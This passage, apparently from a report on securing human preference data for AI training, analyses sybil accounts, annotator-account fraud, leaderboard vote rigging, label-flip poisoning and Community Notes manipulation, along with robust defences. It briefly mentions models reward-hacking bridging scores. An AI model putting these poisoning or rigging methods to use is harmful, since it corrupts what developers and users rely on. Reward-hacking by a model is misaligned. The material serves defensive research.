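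A developer who hires annotators can act as that authority, or rely on governments that issue identity cards. The result supports identity checks, but it shows only that an authority is necessary. Douceur also warns that systems often depend on an authority without making this explicit. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and stops working if the allocation changes. An annotation platform that checks phone numbers and locations depends in the same way on phone companies and internet providers, which aren't responsible for limiting each person to one account.

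### Cheap votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows how easily an attacker can exploit a system with weak identity checks. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, much as a developer fits a reward model. Two teams simulated attacks on it using records of past votes.

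The attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time, given suitable prompts. The simulated attacker voted for that model whenever it appeared and otherwise didn't vote. It took 696 votes to lift the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to lift the fifth-ranked model there.

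The site chooses the two models at random, so the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes and about 206,000 to cast the 3,127.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use nearly all of the wasted prompts. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models also affects the target. If the attacker votes for model A over model C, A's score rises. The target's past results against A then count as results against a stronger model, so the target's score rises too. An attacker who can recognise every model can choose the most useful vote in each pairing. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

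The newer strategy needs hundreds of pairings, and the older one needs tens of thousands. The reported figures, hundreds of votes and roughly a thousand, are closer because the two papers count differently. Min and colleagues count every pairing the attacker uses as a vote, while Huang and colleagues count only those in which the target appears.

Chatbot Arena already limited how often people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users. After Huang's team reported the weakness in August 2024, the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from programs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the defences make an attack substantially more expensive.

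The size of that increase depends on the price of an account. If each account may submit 100 prompts a day, the 45,000 prompts would take 45 accounts ten days, but an attacker who needs only 500 pairings could finish in a day with five accounts. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking, so both papers show only what was possible on an open platform.

### The market in verified accounts

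Paid annotation platforms check identities much more thoroughly, but people still get around them. The best-documented case is Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. It pays freelancers by the task to write prompts and rank answers, at rates that vary by country. Applicants have to supply a phone number, an address, an identity document and tax information.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people trading such accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a dealer with a Kenyan phone number, who began opening an Outlier account in the reporter's name. To appear to be in Spain, the dealer used a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection. Outlier sent a confirmation to the reporter's Spanish phone and asked for photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. The dealer claimed to get ten working accounts a day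 this way.

Another seller offered an account for $70, took the money, asked for and got $30 more, and then demanded another $50 without handing anything over. At the advertised price, 121 accounts would cost $8,470, which is little for a company or government that wants to influence a widely used model. The actual cost would be higher because some sellers keep the money without delivering an account and some accounts don't last. One man who said he ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, he had got as many accounts past the checks as OpenAI had contractors for InstructGPT.

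Business Insider's *AI training is booming* suggests that the trade is widespread. It found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake training accounts, about 40 of which were removed for breaking the site's rules. Internal records showed that Scale AI had fought this kind of fraud and restricted users from some countries.

Many of these accounts would pass even a perfect identity check, because the document is genuine and its owner has agreed to lend it. The fraud begins when someone else does the work. To prevent it, a platform has to keep checking who is at the keyboard, which is more intrusive than inspecting a passport once.

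### Fraud for pay and intent to steer

Most people who use borrowed accounts want better wages. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that he split the earnings equally with the account's Canadian owner. He said that avoiding detection depended entirely on the quality of the work, because people who submitted poor work had their accounts suspended.

Such a worker may label honestly under a false name. The labels can still mislead a developer who wants to know what people in Canada prefer, but they don't push the reward model towards a hidden goal. AlgorithmWatch reports no buyer who wanted to push a model that way, but the same dealers could sell accounts to one and would have little reason to ask what the accounts were for.

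Contractors who secretly use AI also seem to want easier money. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, two of them through the company Mercor. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and called it "a little boost" in joyless work. Mercor said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

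A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, described sabotaging the work by sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. An identity check would not have helped, because the company had hired a real person who did the work personally.

A lone saboteur could reasonably doubt that they would have much effect. If 40 contractors each label the same number of comparisons and one always picks the worse answer, a preference that honest people hold by 80 to 20 becomes 78 to 22, and the learned reward gap between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 1.27. That slightly weakens the reward for good answers everywhere but doesn't promote any particular falsehood. To promote one, the contractor would have to target it and would probably need accomplices.

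The public record therefore contains a good deal of fraud for pay, one person who sabotaged without a particular target, and no confirmed case of coordinated annotators steering a commercial model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Fraudsters who submit careless work in bulk are relatively easy to catch, but an attacker who answers honestly except on one subject would look like a good employee. A company that did catch one might not announce it.

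### Annotators who copy the same AI

Contractors who rely on the same chatbot can distort a reward model as much as sybils do, even though they are different people who have never met. In the hundred-vote example, it took 32 attackers to reverse the result. If 32 contractors instead paste the two answers into the same chatbot and submit its choice of B, they reverse the result too.

The reason is that averaging removes errors only if they are independent. If the errors of any two annotators have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ annotators is only as reliable as that of

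$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 1, as when one person controls every account and always gives the same answer, the effective number is one. A much weaker link still does a lot of damage. A hundred annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine independent ones. Hiring more doesn't help much, since the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is ten in this case.

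In practice, contractors use different chatbots and prompt them differently, and the same chatbot may not give the same answer twice, so the correlation between their votes is below 1. If the chatbot judges well, copying its answers may improve the labels. But a chatbot that favours long or flattering answers will push many votes the same way on thousands of prompts. An attacker who could influence the chatbot would also influence those votes, without opening any annotator accounts.

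Copied choices are also hard to detect. According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and are told not to use AI detection tools because they are unreliable. Most of these clues apply to written comments. A copied choice between two answers contains no text to inspect, and the annotator can avoid suspicion by waiting a few minutes before clicking. A check on agreement would favour such annotators, as it would sybils.

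### Real people for hire

Verification makes collusion more expensive, but people have long sold votes and ratings online. In *A black market for upvotes and likes*, Héder (2018) tracked a year of activity on Microworkers, a website where customers pay for very small jobs. Customers posted 7,426 campaigns with about 1.86 million tasks in total. Almost 90% of the tasks involved online promotion, including the manipulation of online votes.

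The average campaign had about 250 tasks, roughly twice the 121 votes needed in the migraine example. A customer who can buy 250 upvotes from real people could presumably buy 250 thumbs-up clicks on a chatbot's answers. The workers might not know they were helping to train a model.

This would be harder to arrange among contractors. The attacker would have to find people who work on the right project, and randomly assigning questions would keep most of them away from the target subject. A bribed contractor also risks losing regular income for a small payment. Identity checks therefore work best when the developer also controls who sees which question. If the developer lets contractors write their own prompts, a few verified contractors can still collude and concentrate their votes on one subject.

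The same weakness makes ordinary users' feedback difficult to protect, and few users would prove their identity just to rate a response. A developer could count only paying subscribers' feedback, but this would exclude everyone who uses the free version, and at $20 a month, an attacker could still buy 121 accounts for $2,420. Limiting the number of ratings per account is easier and stops an attacker from voting 121 times with one account, but not from using 121 accounts or paying 121 real users.

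Developers could avoid the problem by training only on contractors' labels, but they would lose information about what people want when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. Contractors working through assigned tasks can't fully supply that information, so developers who want it have to accept some labels from people they can't identify.

### What the checks cost workers

Even where thorough checks are possible, they intrude on honest annotators' privacy and sometimes cost them income. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the company puts workers through "invasive biometric verification"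 before they can earn money.

In the complaints, noyb alleges that Outlier makes workers repeat face checks run by a company called Persona, lets advertising and analytics tools track them while they work, and has ignored their requests to see their own data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale AI denies wrongdoing and says it discloses its practices to contributors, who have to consent to them. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

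Only the face checks have much to do with keeping out sybils. A tracker that sends LinkedIn or Facebook the page a worker is viewing doesn't show whether the worker owns the account. If noyb is right about the trackers, Outlier could remove them without making an attack easier. The face checks are harder to give up because they are one of the few ways to catch someone working on a borrowed account.

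Outlier also monitors workers' screens on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the software takes a screenshot about once a minute, and these may show private messages or other open tabs. Workers can refuse, but they lose access to paid sessions on those projects. In severe cases, an automated system can suspend an account or withhold pay based on a single screenshot. Scale AI says that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and make sure it pays people correctly.

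Most of the people such systems flag may be innocent, because attackers are probably rare. noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. Suppose 900 of them are attackers, and a check catches 90% of attackers but also flags 1% of honest workers. It would flag 810 attackers and about 9,000 honest workers, so more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent. Human review could clear many of them, but it would take time and they would lose wages. The 90 attackers the check missed would keep working with verified accounts.

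## The case for combining judgments robustly

Since some attackers will pass any identity check, a developer could instead combine judgments using a rule that limits dishonest annotators' influence. If the rule works, the honest majority's judgments provide enough information for training without an outside anchor.

### Means and medians

Suppose nine honest annotators score an answer, each giving a different score from 1 to 9. The mean and the median are both 5. An attacker then opens four accounts that each give a score of 100. The mean rises to about 34, far above any honest score, but the median rises only to 7. The median depends on how many scores lie on each side of it, so a fake score of 100 moves it no further than a fake score of 10.

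This protection ends abruptly. With eight fake accounts, the median is 9, still a score that an honest person gave, but with ten it is 100. A rule that treats all accounts alike can't avoid this, because it can't identify the smaller group as the honest one. Learning from data that are mostly bad requires outside help, such as a small set of trusted data.

Preference labels already have some of the median's protection. An annotator who compares two answers can only pick one of them, so nobody can submit an extreme value such as 100. If we write a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the median vote is the majority's choice. Taking the median therefore adds no further protection on a single pair, and 121 votes still reverse the preference in the migraine example.

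The median is more useful when a developer uses each annotator's many labels to estimate how strongly that person cares about something, such as brevity or caution. Annotators can exaggerate how much they care, which moves a mean further toward what they want.

### Making honesty the best policy

Suppose the annotator who gave a 7 wants the final score to be 7. If the developer takes the mean, the annotator can get that score by reporting 25 instead. Lying doesn't help if the developer takes the median, because reporting 25 leaves the result at 5 and reporting anything below 5 moves it further from 7.

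Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to RLHF. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ to labeler $i$, measured by that labeler's true reward function. A training method is strategyproof if, for every labeler,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[J_i(\pi(D_i^{*}, D_{-i}))] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[J_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))]$$

where $D_i^{*}$ is the labeler's honest data, $\tilde D_i$ is data labelled according to any made-up reward function, and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's data, which stays fixed. In words, no labeler can expect a better policy by lying, whatever the others do.

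They prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences lack this property, and that in one of them a single lying labeler can do almost unlimited damage. In their worst case, one labeler disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. This gives the labeler enough weight to pull the policy away from what the others want.

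However, with $k$ labelers, any fully strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

Both kinds of rule can produce very bad results. Suppose there are 40 labelers and the method always follows the first. That labeler values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other 39 value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which has an average value of 0.025, even though B's average is almost 1. More data doesn't help, because the method picks A even when it has everyone's preferences.

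To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set each relevant feature of its answers independently of the others. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction the combined reward favours. That direction depends only on whether the median labeler wants more or less of the feature, so labelers gain nothing by exaggerating. The assumption is demanding because real features often conflict, as brevity and thoroughness do.

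Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of values that makes the observed labels most probable.)

1. Fit a separate reward function to each labeler's data. Each function is a weighted sum of known features.
2. Draw a region around each labeler's estimated weights that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. The more comparisons the labeler has made, the smaller the region.
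3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its expected reward under whichever plausible median is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three labelers give caution weights of 0.2, 0.4 and −5, and the third is exaggerating wildly. The mean is about −1.5, which would train the model to be reckless. The median is 0.2, so the model learns to be cautious.

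Because the algorithm has to estimate the weights, it is only approximately strategyproof. A labeler's gain from lying is at most proportional to

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the policies that training might produce. Quadrupling $n$ halves the most that anyone can gain by lying.

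The loss in performance, compared with the policy that is best for the labelers on average, is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures coverage of the best policy only. The left-hand term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as labelers join. The right-hand term is the cost of estimating each labeler's reward separately, and it grows with the number of labelers. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of labelers means that each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant, so the developer needs eight times as many labels in total. A company might manage this with 40 contractors. It can't do it with users who each click thumbs-up twice a year.

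### One liar or many accounts

Strategyproofness covers changes to one labeler's data with everyone else's held fixed, but someone with many accounts can change many labelers' data at once. If the labeler who reported −5 opens two more accounts that do the same, the five weights are 0.2, 0.4, −5, −5 and −5, and the median is −5. The attacker gets the result they wanted without violating the guarantee, because none of these accounts could have achieved it alone.

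The sybils can answer truthfully if their owner really does want a reckless model, and strategyproofness does not determine how many times one person's opinion should count.

Giving every labeler equal weight also changes which attacks are easy. If the five busiest of WebGPT's 56 or so contractors colluded, they would control about half of an ordinary reward model's training labels, but only five of the 56 estimates that go into a median. But a new account that does much less work now counts as much as a prolific contractor. If the 56 honest contractors split 30 to 26 on whether the model should be more cautious, an attacker needs only five accounts to reverse the result. The median therefore makes identity checks more important, because an attacker can gain influence by creating more accounts.

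### Correcting labels one at a time

Robust losses don't need to know who gave each label. They change how strongly a label pulls on the reward model when it looks wrong. R3M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, gives each label $i$ its own correction term $\delta_i$ and minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\mathrm{gap}_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

summed over all labels. Here $\mathrm{gap}_i$ is the reward of the answer the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other. A positive $\delta_i$ explains away a label that the reward model finds surprising, and the penalty $\lambda$ makes such excuses costly, so most labels should get none. The best correction has a simple formula:

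$$\delta_i = \max\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - \mathrm{gap}_i,\; 0\}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the logarithm is zero. A label that agrees with the reward model gets no correction, and one that contradicts it by a gap of 3 gets a correction of 3. R3M in effect caps the pull of every label at $\lambda$, so the correction reduces the contradicting label's pull from 0.95 to 0.5.

The cap strengthens whichever side has more votes. In the migraine example, where honest annotators prefer A by four to one, R3M with $\lambda$ at 0.5 learns odds of seven to one for A, because it discounts the minority. But if attackers add 280 votes for B, enough to make an ordinary reward model favour B by two to one, R3M favours B by three to one, because the honest votes for A are now the surprising ones and R3M discounts them instead.

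Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the reward about as accurately as it would from clean data if few enough labels are corrupted. Their bound on the error includes a term proportional to $s/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels and $n$ is the size of the dataset. This term shrinks to zero only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so it remains if a constant 1% of labels are corrupted.

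The theorem also measures error as an average over all training pairs, which can hide a successful attack on a small topic. With 121 planted votes, the learned gap on migraine falls from 1.39 to just below zero, but the squared error averaged over all 100,121 pairs is only about 0.006. A reward model could therefore satisfy a very tight bound on average error and still favor the herb.

R3M improved training on ordinary data in experiments. Bukharin and colleagues combined it with DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two public preference datasets, and an AI judge compared the results with the model before preference training. On dialogue, the model trained with R3M won 64% of comparisons and the one trained with plain DPO won 60%. On summarisation, the figures were 62% and 58%. R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels, and the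 AI model Claude 3's judgments differed from these labels more often than from the rest.

They also flipped some of the labels in these datasets, but only at random. A harder test used simulated robots and flipped the labels on the clearest pairs, those with the largest true difference in reward. At the highest setting, which flipped about a quarter of the labels, robots trained with R3M earned 16% to 26% of the reward they could earn with a perfect reward function, compared with 8% to 21% without R3M. R3M was better on all three tasks, but the robots did not come close to learning any of them with either method.

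### Noise correction under a targeted attack

A developer can also delete the labels that could do the most harm. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) test this approach, called trimming, against the kind of attack they designed in their earlier paper. For the simplified policies they study, the possible damage from flipping a label depends only on how much the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate it before training, without knowing which labels are false.

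The Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels are false. The developer sets $K$ by guessing the largest number of labels that were flipped. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Pairs of very different answers are often informative, so trimming throws away good data. The guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, while setting it too high discards honest labels unnecessarily.

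Yang and colleagues trained policies on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They chose which labels to flip in one of three ways: at random, to do the most damage possible, or to steer training toward a specific target policy. That target was as far from the reference policy as the policy trained on clean labels, but in the opposite direction.

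They compared trimming with several existing variants of DPO. One of these, rDPO, assumes that each label has the same known chance of being wrong and corrects for it. Another, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to labels that the model considers unlikely. The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy and a policy trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Most damaging pairs | Targeted attack |
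|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| rDPO | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Trim-K | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Soft trimming | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| DPO with an extra pull to the reference | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Trim-K with the same pull | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

rDPO did best against random flips, which it was designed to handle. Under the targeted attack, however, both noise-robust variants ended up more than three times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. Fu and colleagues had also found a noise-robust loss more vulnerable to poisoning, so this result is probably not a fluke.

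rDPO's correction for label noise suggests why. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a true split of 75 to 25 looks like 60 to 40, so when 60% of labels favour B, rDPO trains the model as if the true figure were 75%. This is right for random noise, but if attackers created the 60% by flipping labels on purpose, rDPO strengthens their false majority. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that the model fits poorly, and once a model has started to fit the attackers' labels, those are the honest ones.

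Trimming worked very well when the attackers flipped exactly the pairs it removes. But only 42% of the targeted attackers' flips were among the trimmed pairs. Against them, Trim-K did slightly worse than no defence, because it removed many honest labels and missed most of the false ones.

The large improvement under the targeted attack came from pulling the policy towards the reference. Yang and colleagues had trained that reference on the same comparisons before flipping any labels, so it was in effect an anchor that the attackers couldn't alter. With clean data, however, the pull left the policy 0.07 away from where plain DPO would have ended up. Adding trimming to the pull reduced the distance under attack only from 0.13 to 0.12.

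Two other variants, designed for differences between the people who label and the people who use the model, did slightly better under the targeted attack, at about 0.10 and 0.11. They scored between 0.09 and 0.10 even when nobody had attacked the data, so they too gave up some performance on clean data in exchange for resistance. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sorts robust versions of DPO by the mismatch they address, such as noisy labels or a changed mix of user groups, but none of its categories covers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

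These experiments used a very simple policy that scores fixed numerical summaries of answers, not a full language model. They are good evidence that correcting for random errors can make a deliberate attack worse, but the exact distances probably wouldn't carry over to a commercial system.

### Agreement across camps

Medians and robust losses treat annotators as interchangeable. A bridging score also takes into account who usually disagrees with whom, and is higher when people who usually disagree agree. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write short notes to correct misleading posts and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta uses the same basic algorithm.

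The core of Community Notes predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Ratings run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". The term $\mu$ is the general tendency of all users to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is compared with others. The number $f_u$ places the user on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually corresponds to political orientation, and $f_n$ places the note on the same scale. The note's intercept, $i_n$, is the support that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, without labels for users' political orientation.

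For a single note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope is $f_n$, and the line's height at the neutral viewpoint, minus $\mu$, is the intercept $i_n$. Suppose ten raters sit at −0.5 and ten at +0.5, all of average generosity, and $\mu$ is 0.17. If everyone rates a note helpful, the line is flat and the intercept is 0.83. If only the +0.5 group does, the line is steep and the intercept is 0.33.

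X's main threshold for publishing a note is an intercept of 0.40, so the partisan note fails. If 900 more people from the +0.5 camp rate it helpful, almost 99% of all ratings are positive, but votes from one camp can't make up for missing support from the other. The line still passes through the same two averages, so the intercept stays at 0.33.

This calculation leaves out the penalties that keep the learned numbers small. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm tends to attribute support to shared viewpoint when either could explain it. If everyone in the +0.5 camp rates a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the intercept is at most 0.37, again just short of the threshold.

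According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the penalty also works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. To be published, a note with ten real ratings has to average about 0.76 after the other terms are taken out, whereas a note with a hundred needs only 0.44. This makes it harder to publish a note with a few quick votes, but it also delays good notes. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

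Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the intercept as a reward for language models that write notes, an approach they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how users of many different types would rate a draft. The intercept would be calculated from those predicted ratings, and the language model would be trained to raise it. Humans would still rate the finished notes.

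The same method could in principle train a chatbot, and it would weaken the simplest sybil attacks. If 121 new accounts all praise the migraine herb and agree with one another about everything else, the algorithm would treat them as one more camp. But the algorithm can only place people on a scale if they have rated many of the same things. Thousands of users may rate one note on X, while usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer. A developer would have to show the same answers to many people, or use a model to predict how others would have rated them.

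### Faking both camps

Attackers can exploit bridging to block notes that deserve publication or to publish notes that don't. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied blocking by running X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes that leaned towards one side, and rated everything else honestly.

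When about 20% of raters were coordinated, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while helpful notes on the other side were unaffected. Attackers needed to make up 5% to 19% of raters to block 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether those raters mostly rated notes from one side. The attack was easiest when honest raters were divided, which is when people most need a bridging system.

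Community Notes has a filter that should catch such raters. It removes anyone whose ratings match the final decision on a note less than two-thirds of the time, but the ratings themselves determine that decision. Truong and colleagues show that when raters who independently mark down every helpful note are rare, the filter removes most of them. When these raters reach about 12% of the population, they shift the decisions so far that their own ratings start to look accurate.

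X's public data include more than a million raters, so an attacker would need over 200,000 accounts to reach twenty percent. But that many accounts would suppress helpful notes across one whole side of politics, and most attackers want something smaller.

*Gaming Consensus*, by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford University and X (2026), shows that an attacker can get a single note published with few resources. In the first phase of the attack, the attacker's accounts rate ordinary notes so that the algorithm places the accounts at different points on the scale of viewpoints. This requires predicting where each note will fall on the scale, which a small neural network can do reasonably well from the note's text. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4. In the second phase, all the accounts rate the target note as helpful, and the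 algorithm wrongly treats them as people who normally disagree.

Using real ratings from X, Selvam and colleagues calculated how many such votes each recent note would need to pass the publication threshold of 0.40. Among notes with at least ten ratings and an intercept below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% could pass with fewer than ten added ratings if the fake accounts can take up even the most extreme viewpoints on the scale. The figure was 7.0% within the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected, with intercepts below −0.05, could be published this way.

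They estimate the cost at $30.50 for one note, mostly for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. Bridging forces an attacker to build a history for each account, which a simple vote count would not. But software can build that history cheaply, and the attacker can reuse the accounts.

The algorithm also has odd properties that an attacker could exploit. If most of a note's supporters are clustered on one side, an account further out on the same side can raise the intercept by rating the note "not helpful", because this tilts the line so that it is higher at the neutral point. Laprevotte describes the reverse case, in which a supportive rating lowers a note's score. Laprevotte's alternative rule publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight separate measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. Under this rule, a supportive rating can't count against a note,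 and publication requires enough margin that one more hostile rating wouldn't undo the decision.

Selvam and colleagues tested only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but the attack is designed to supply those. In response to the study, X added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't publish the note.

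Asking a random sample of contributors to rate each note works, like assigning questions to contractors at random, because the attacker can no longer choose where to vote. If X asks 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get ten of them into the sample, which raises the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. A chatbot developer could do something similar by asking randomly chosen users to compare answers to questions they didn't write. Controlling who judges what improves security here without changing the formula for combining the ratings.

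### Mistakes that everyone shares

All of these rules detect disagreement by comparing each annotator or label with the rest, so they can't detect a mistake that all the honest annotators make. Suppose a confident tone leads all nine annotators in the opening example to score an answer three points too high. Their scores run from 4 to 12, and the mean and the median are both 8. Nine people who correctly rated the answer three points higher would have produced the same scores, so no formula can distinguish the two cases using the scores alone.

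Bridging doesn't solve this problem, since people who disagree about politics can still be misled in the same way. The more a developer relies on agreement across camps, the more reward a model can get by exploiting errors of judgment that every camp shares. Li and colleagues warn that language models trained on bridging scores may learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that seem neutral and well sourced to both camps but are wrong. They also expect such training to favour bland notes that offend nobody.

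The model in training can create a shared error without anyone trying to deceive, because it usually writes the answers that annotators compare. Suppose 80% of its well-written answers recommend a particular brand, but only 20% of its badly written ones do. Annotators don't care about the brand and always choose the better-written answer. When a well-written answer is compared with a badly written one and only one recommends the brand, that one wins 16 times as often as it loses. A reward model that can't fully separate good writing from the brand will partly reward the brand itself. The policy then recommends it more often, and the next round of comparisons may contain an even stronger link.

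Every label in this example is honest and every annotator agrees, so removing outliers would only make the pattern clearer. A developer could expose the problem by asking people to compare equally well-written answers with and without the brand, but would first have to suspect that the brand was involved.

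## The case for a small trusted set of human judgments

A few answers from people the developer trusts can settle questions that untrusted votes cannot, however many are collected. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) gives the example of a survey question about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which more than 60% of respondents confidently got wrong. Collecting more votes would only have confirmed the mistake, but one person who checked an atlas could have corrected it. Trusted answers help in the same way when the majority is lying.

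### When honest annotators are the minority

Suppose 40 contractors label the same thousand pairs. Twenty answer honestly, and the other 20 are attackers who always give the opposite answer. The members of each group agree with one another equally often, so the labels show that there are two groups but not which one is honest.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a less obvious attack on crowdsourced ratings. The attackers copy the honest raters' scores but shuffle them among the items. Their ratings then have the same average and the same level of agreement as the honest ones, so separating the two groups requires a rating from outside the crowd.

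Methods that learn which annotators to trust have the same weakness. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator a weight that can be negative, so a consistent liar's labels count in reverse. If liars outnumber honest annotators, the model can learn the opposite of the intended reward.

Even without attackers, noisy feedback alone isn't enough to estimate its error rate, so rDPO has to assume one. *CleanRM* (2026), which trains reward models on clicks and likes, instead estimates the rate from a few clean labels.

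### A short list of candidates

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied how much anyone can learn when most of the data may be bad. A fraction $\alpha$ of the data is good, and they assume nothing about the rest, which an attacker may have designed after seeing the good part. When $\alpha$ is one half or less, they set two more modest goals. List-decodable learning returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Semi-verified learning also uses a few data points verified to be good to choose from the list.

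Suppose a developer estimates how much weight each of 100 annotators gives to caution. The 30 honest annotators have weights near 0.4, while 40 attackers have weights near −5 and the other 30 attackers near −2. The median is about −2, a weight no honest annotator holds. A list-decodable method would return all three values.

Attackers can't make the list of candidates very long, because each candidate needs support from roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. They also can't do much damage from inside the honest group, because fake data that resemble the honest data barely change the answer, while data that differ a lot form a separate cluster.

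The main theorem about lists has two conditions. The loss for each data point must curve upwards in every direction, with curvature at least $\kappa$, and the good points must not disagree too much about how to improve the answer. If $S$ measures that disagreement, then for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2 it is possible to find at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha}$$

candidates, the best of which is within a distance proportional to

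$$\frac{S}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon}}$$

of the answer that fits the good distribution best. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the list has at most five candidates. Cutting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 more than triples the bound on the error.

The theorem doesn't apply to a reward model fitted directly to preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss for a single pair is flat in most directions. Charikar and colleagues have a weaker result for losses of this kind, but they call it "essentially vacuous" for linear classification, which uses the same logistic loss. The bound is no better than what a model achieves by giving every answer the same score.

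A developer could get around this by treating each annotator as one data point, as in the caution example, because the theory covers averages. This requires at least $d/\alpha$ annotators, where $d$ is the number of features. With 50 features and 20% honest annotators, the developer would need at least 250 people, each with enough labels to estimate their weights. Occasional thumbs-up clicks provide too little information about each user to do this.

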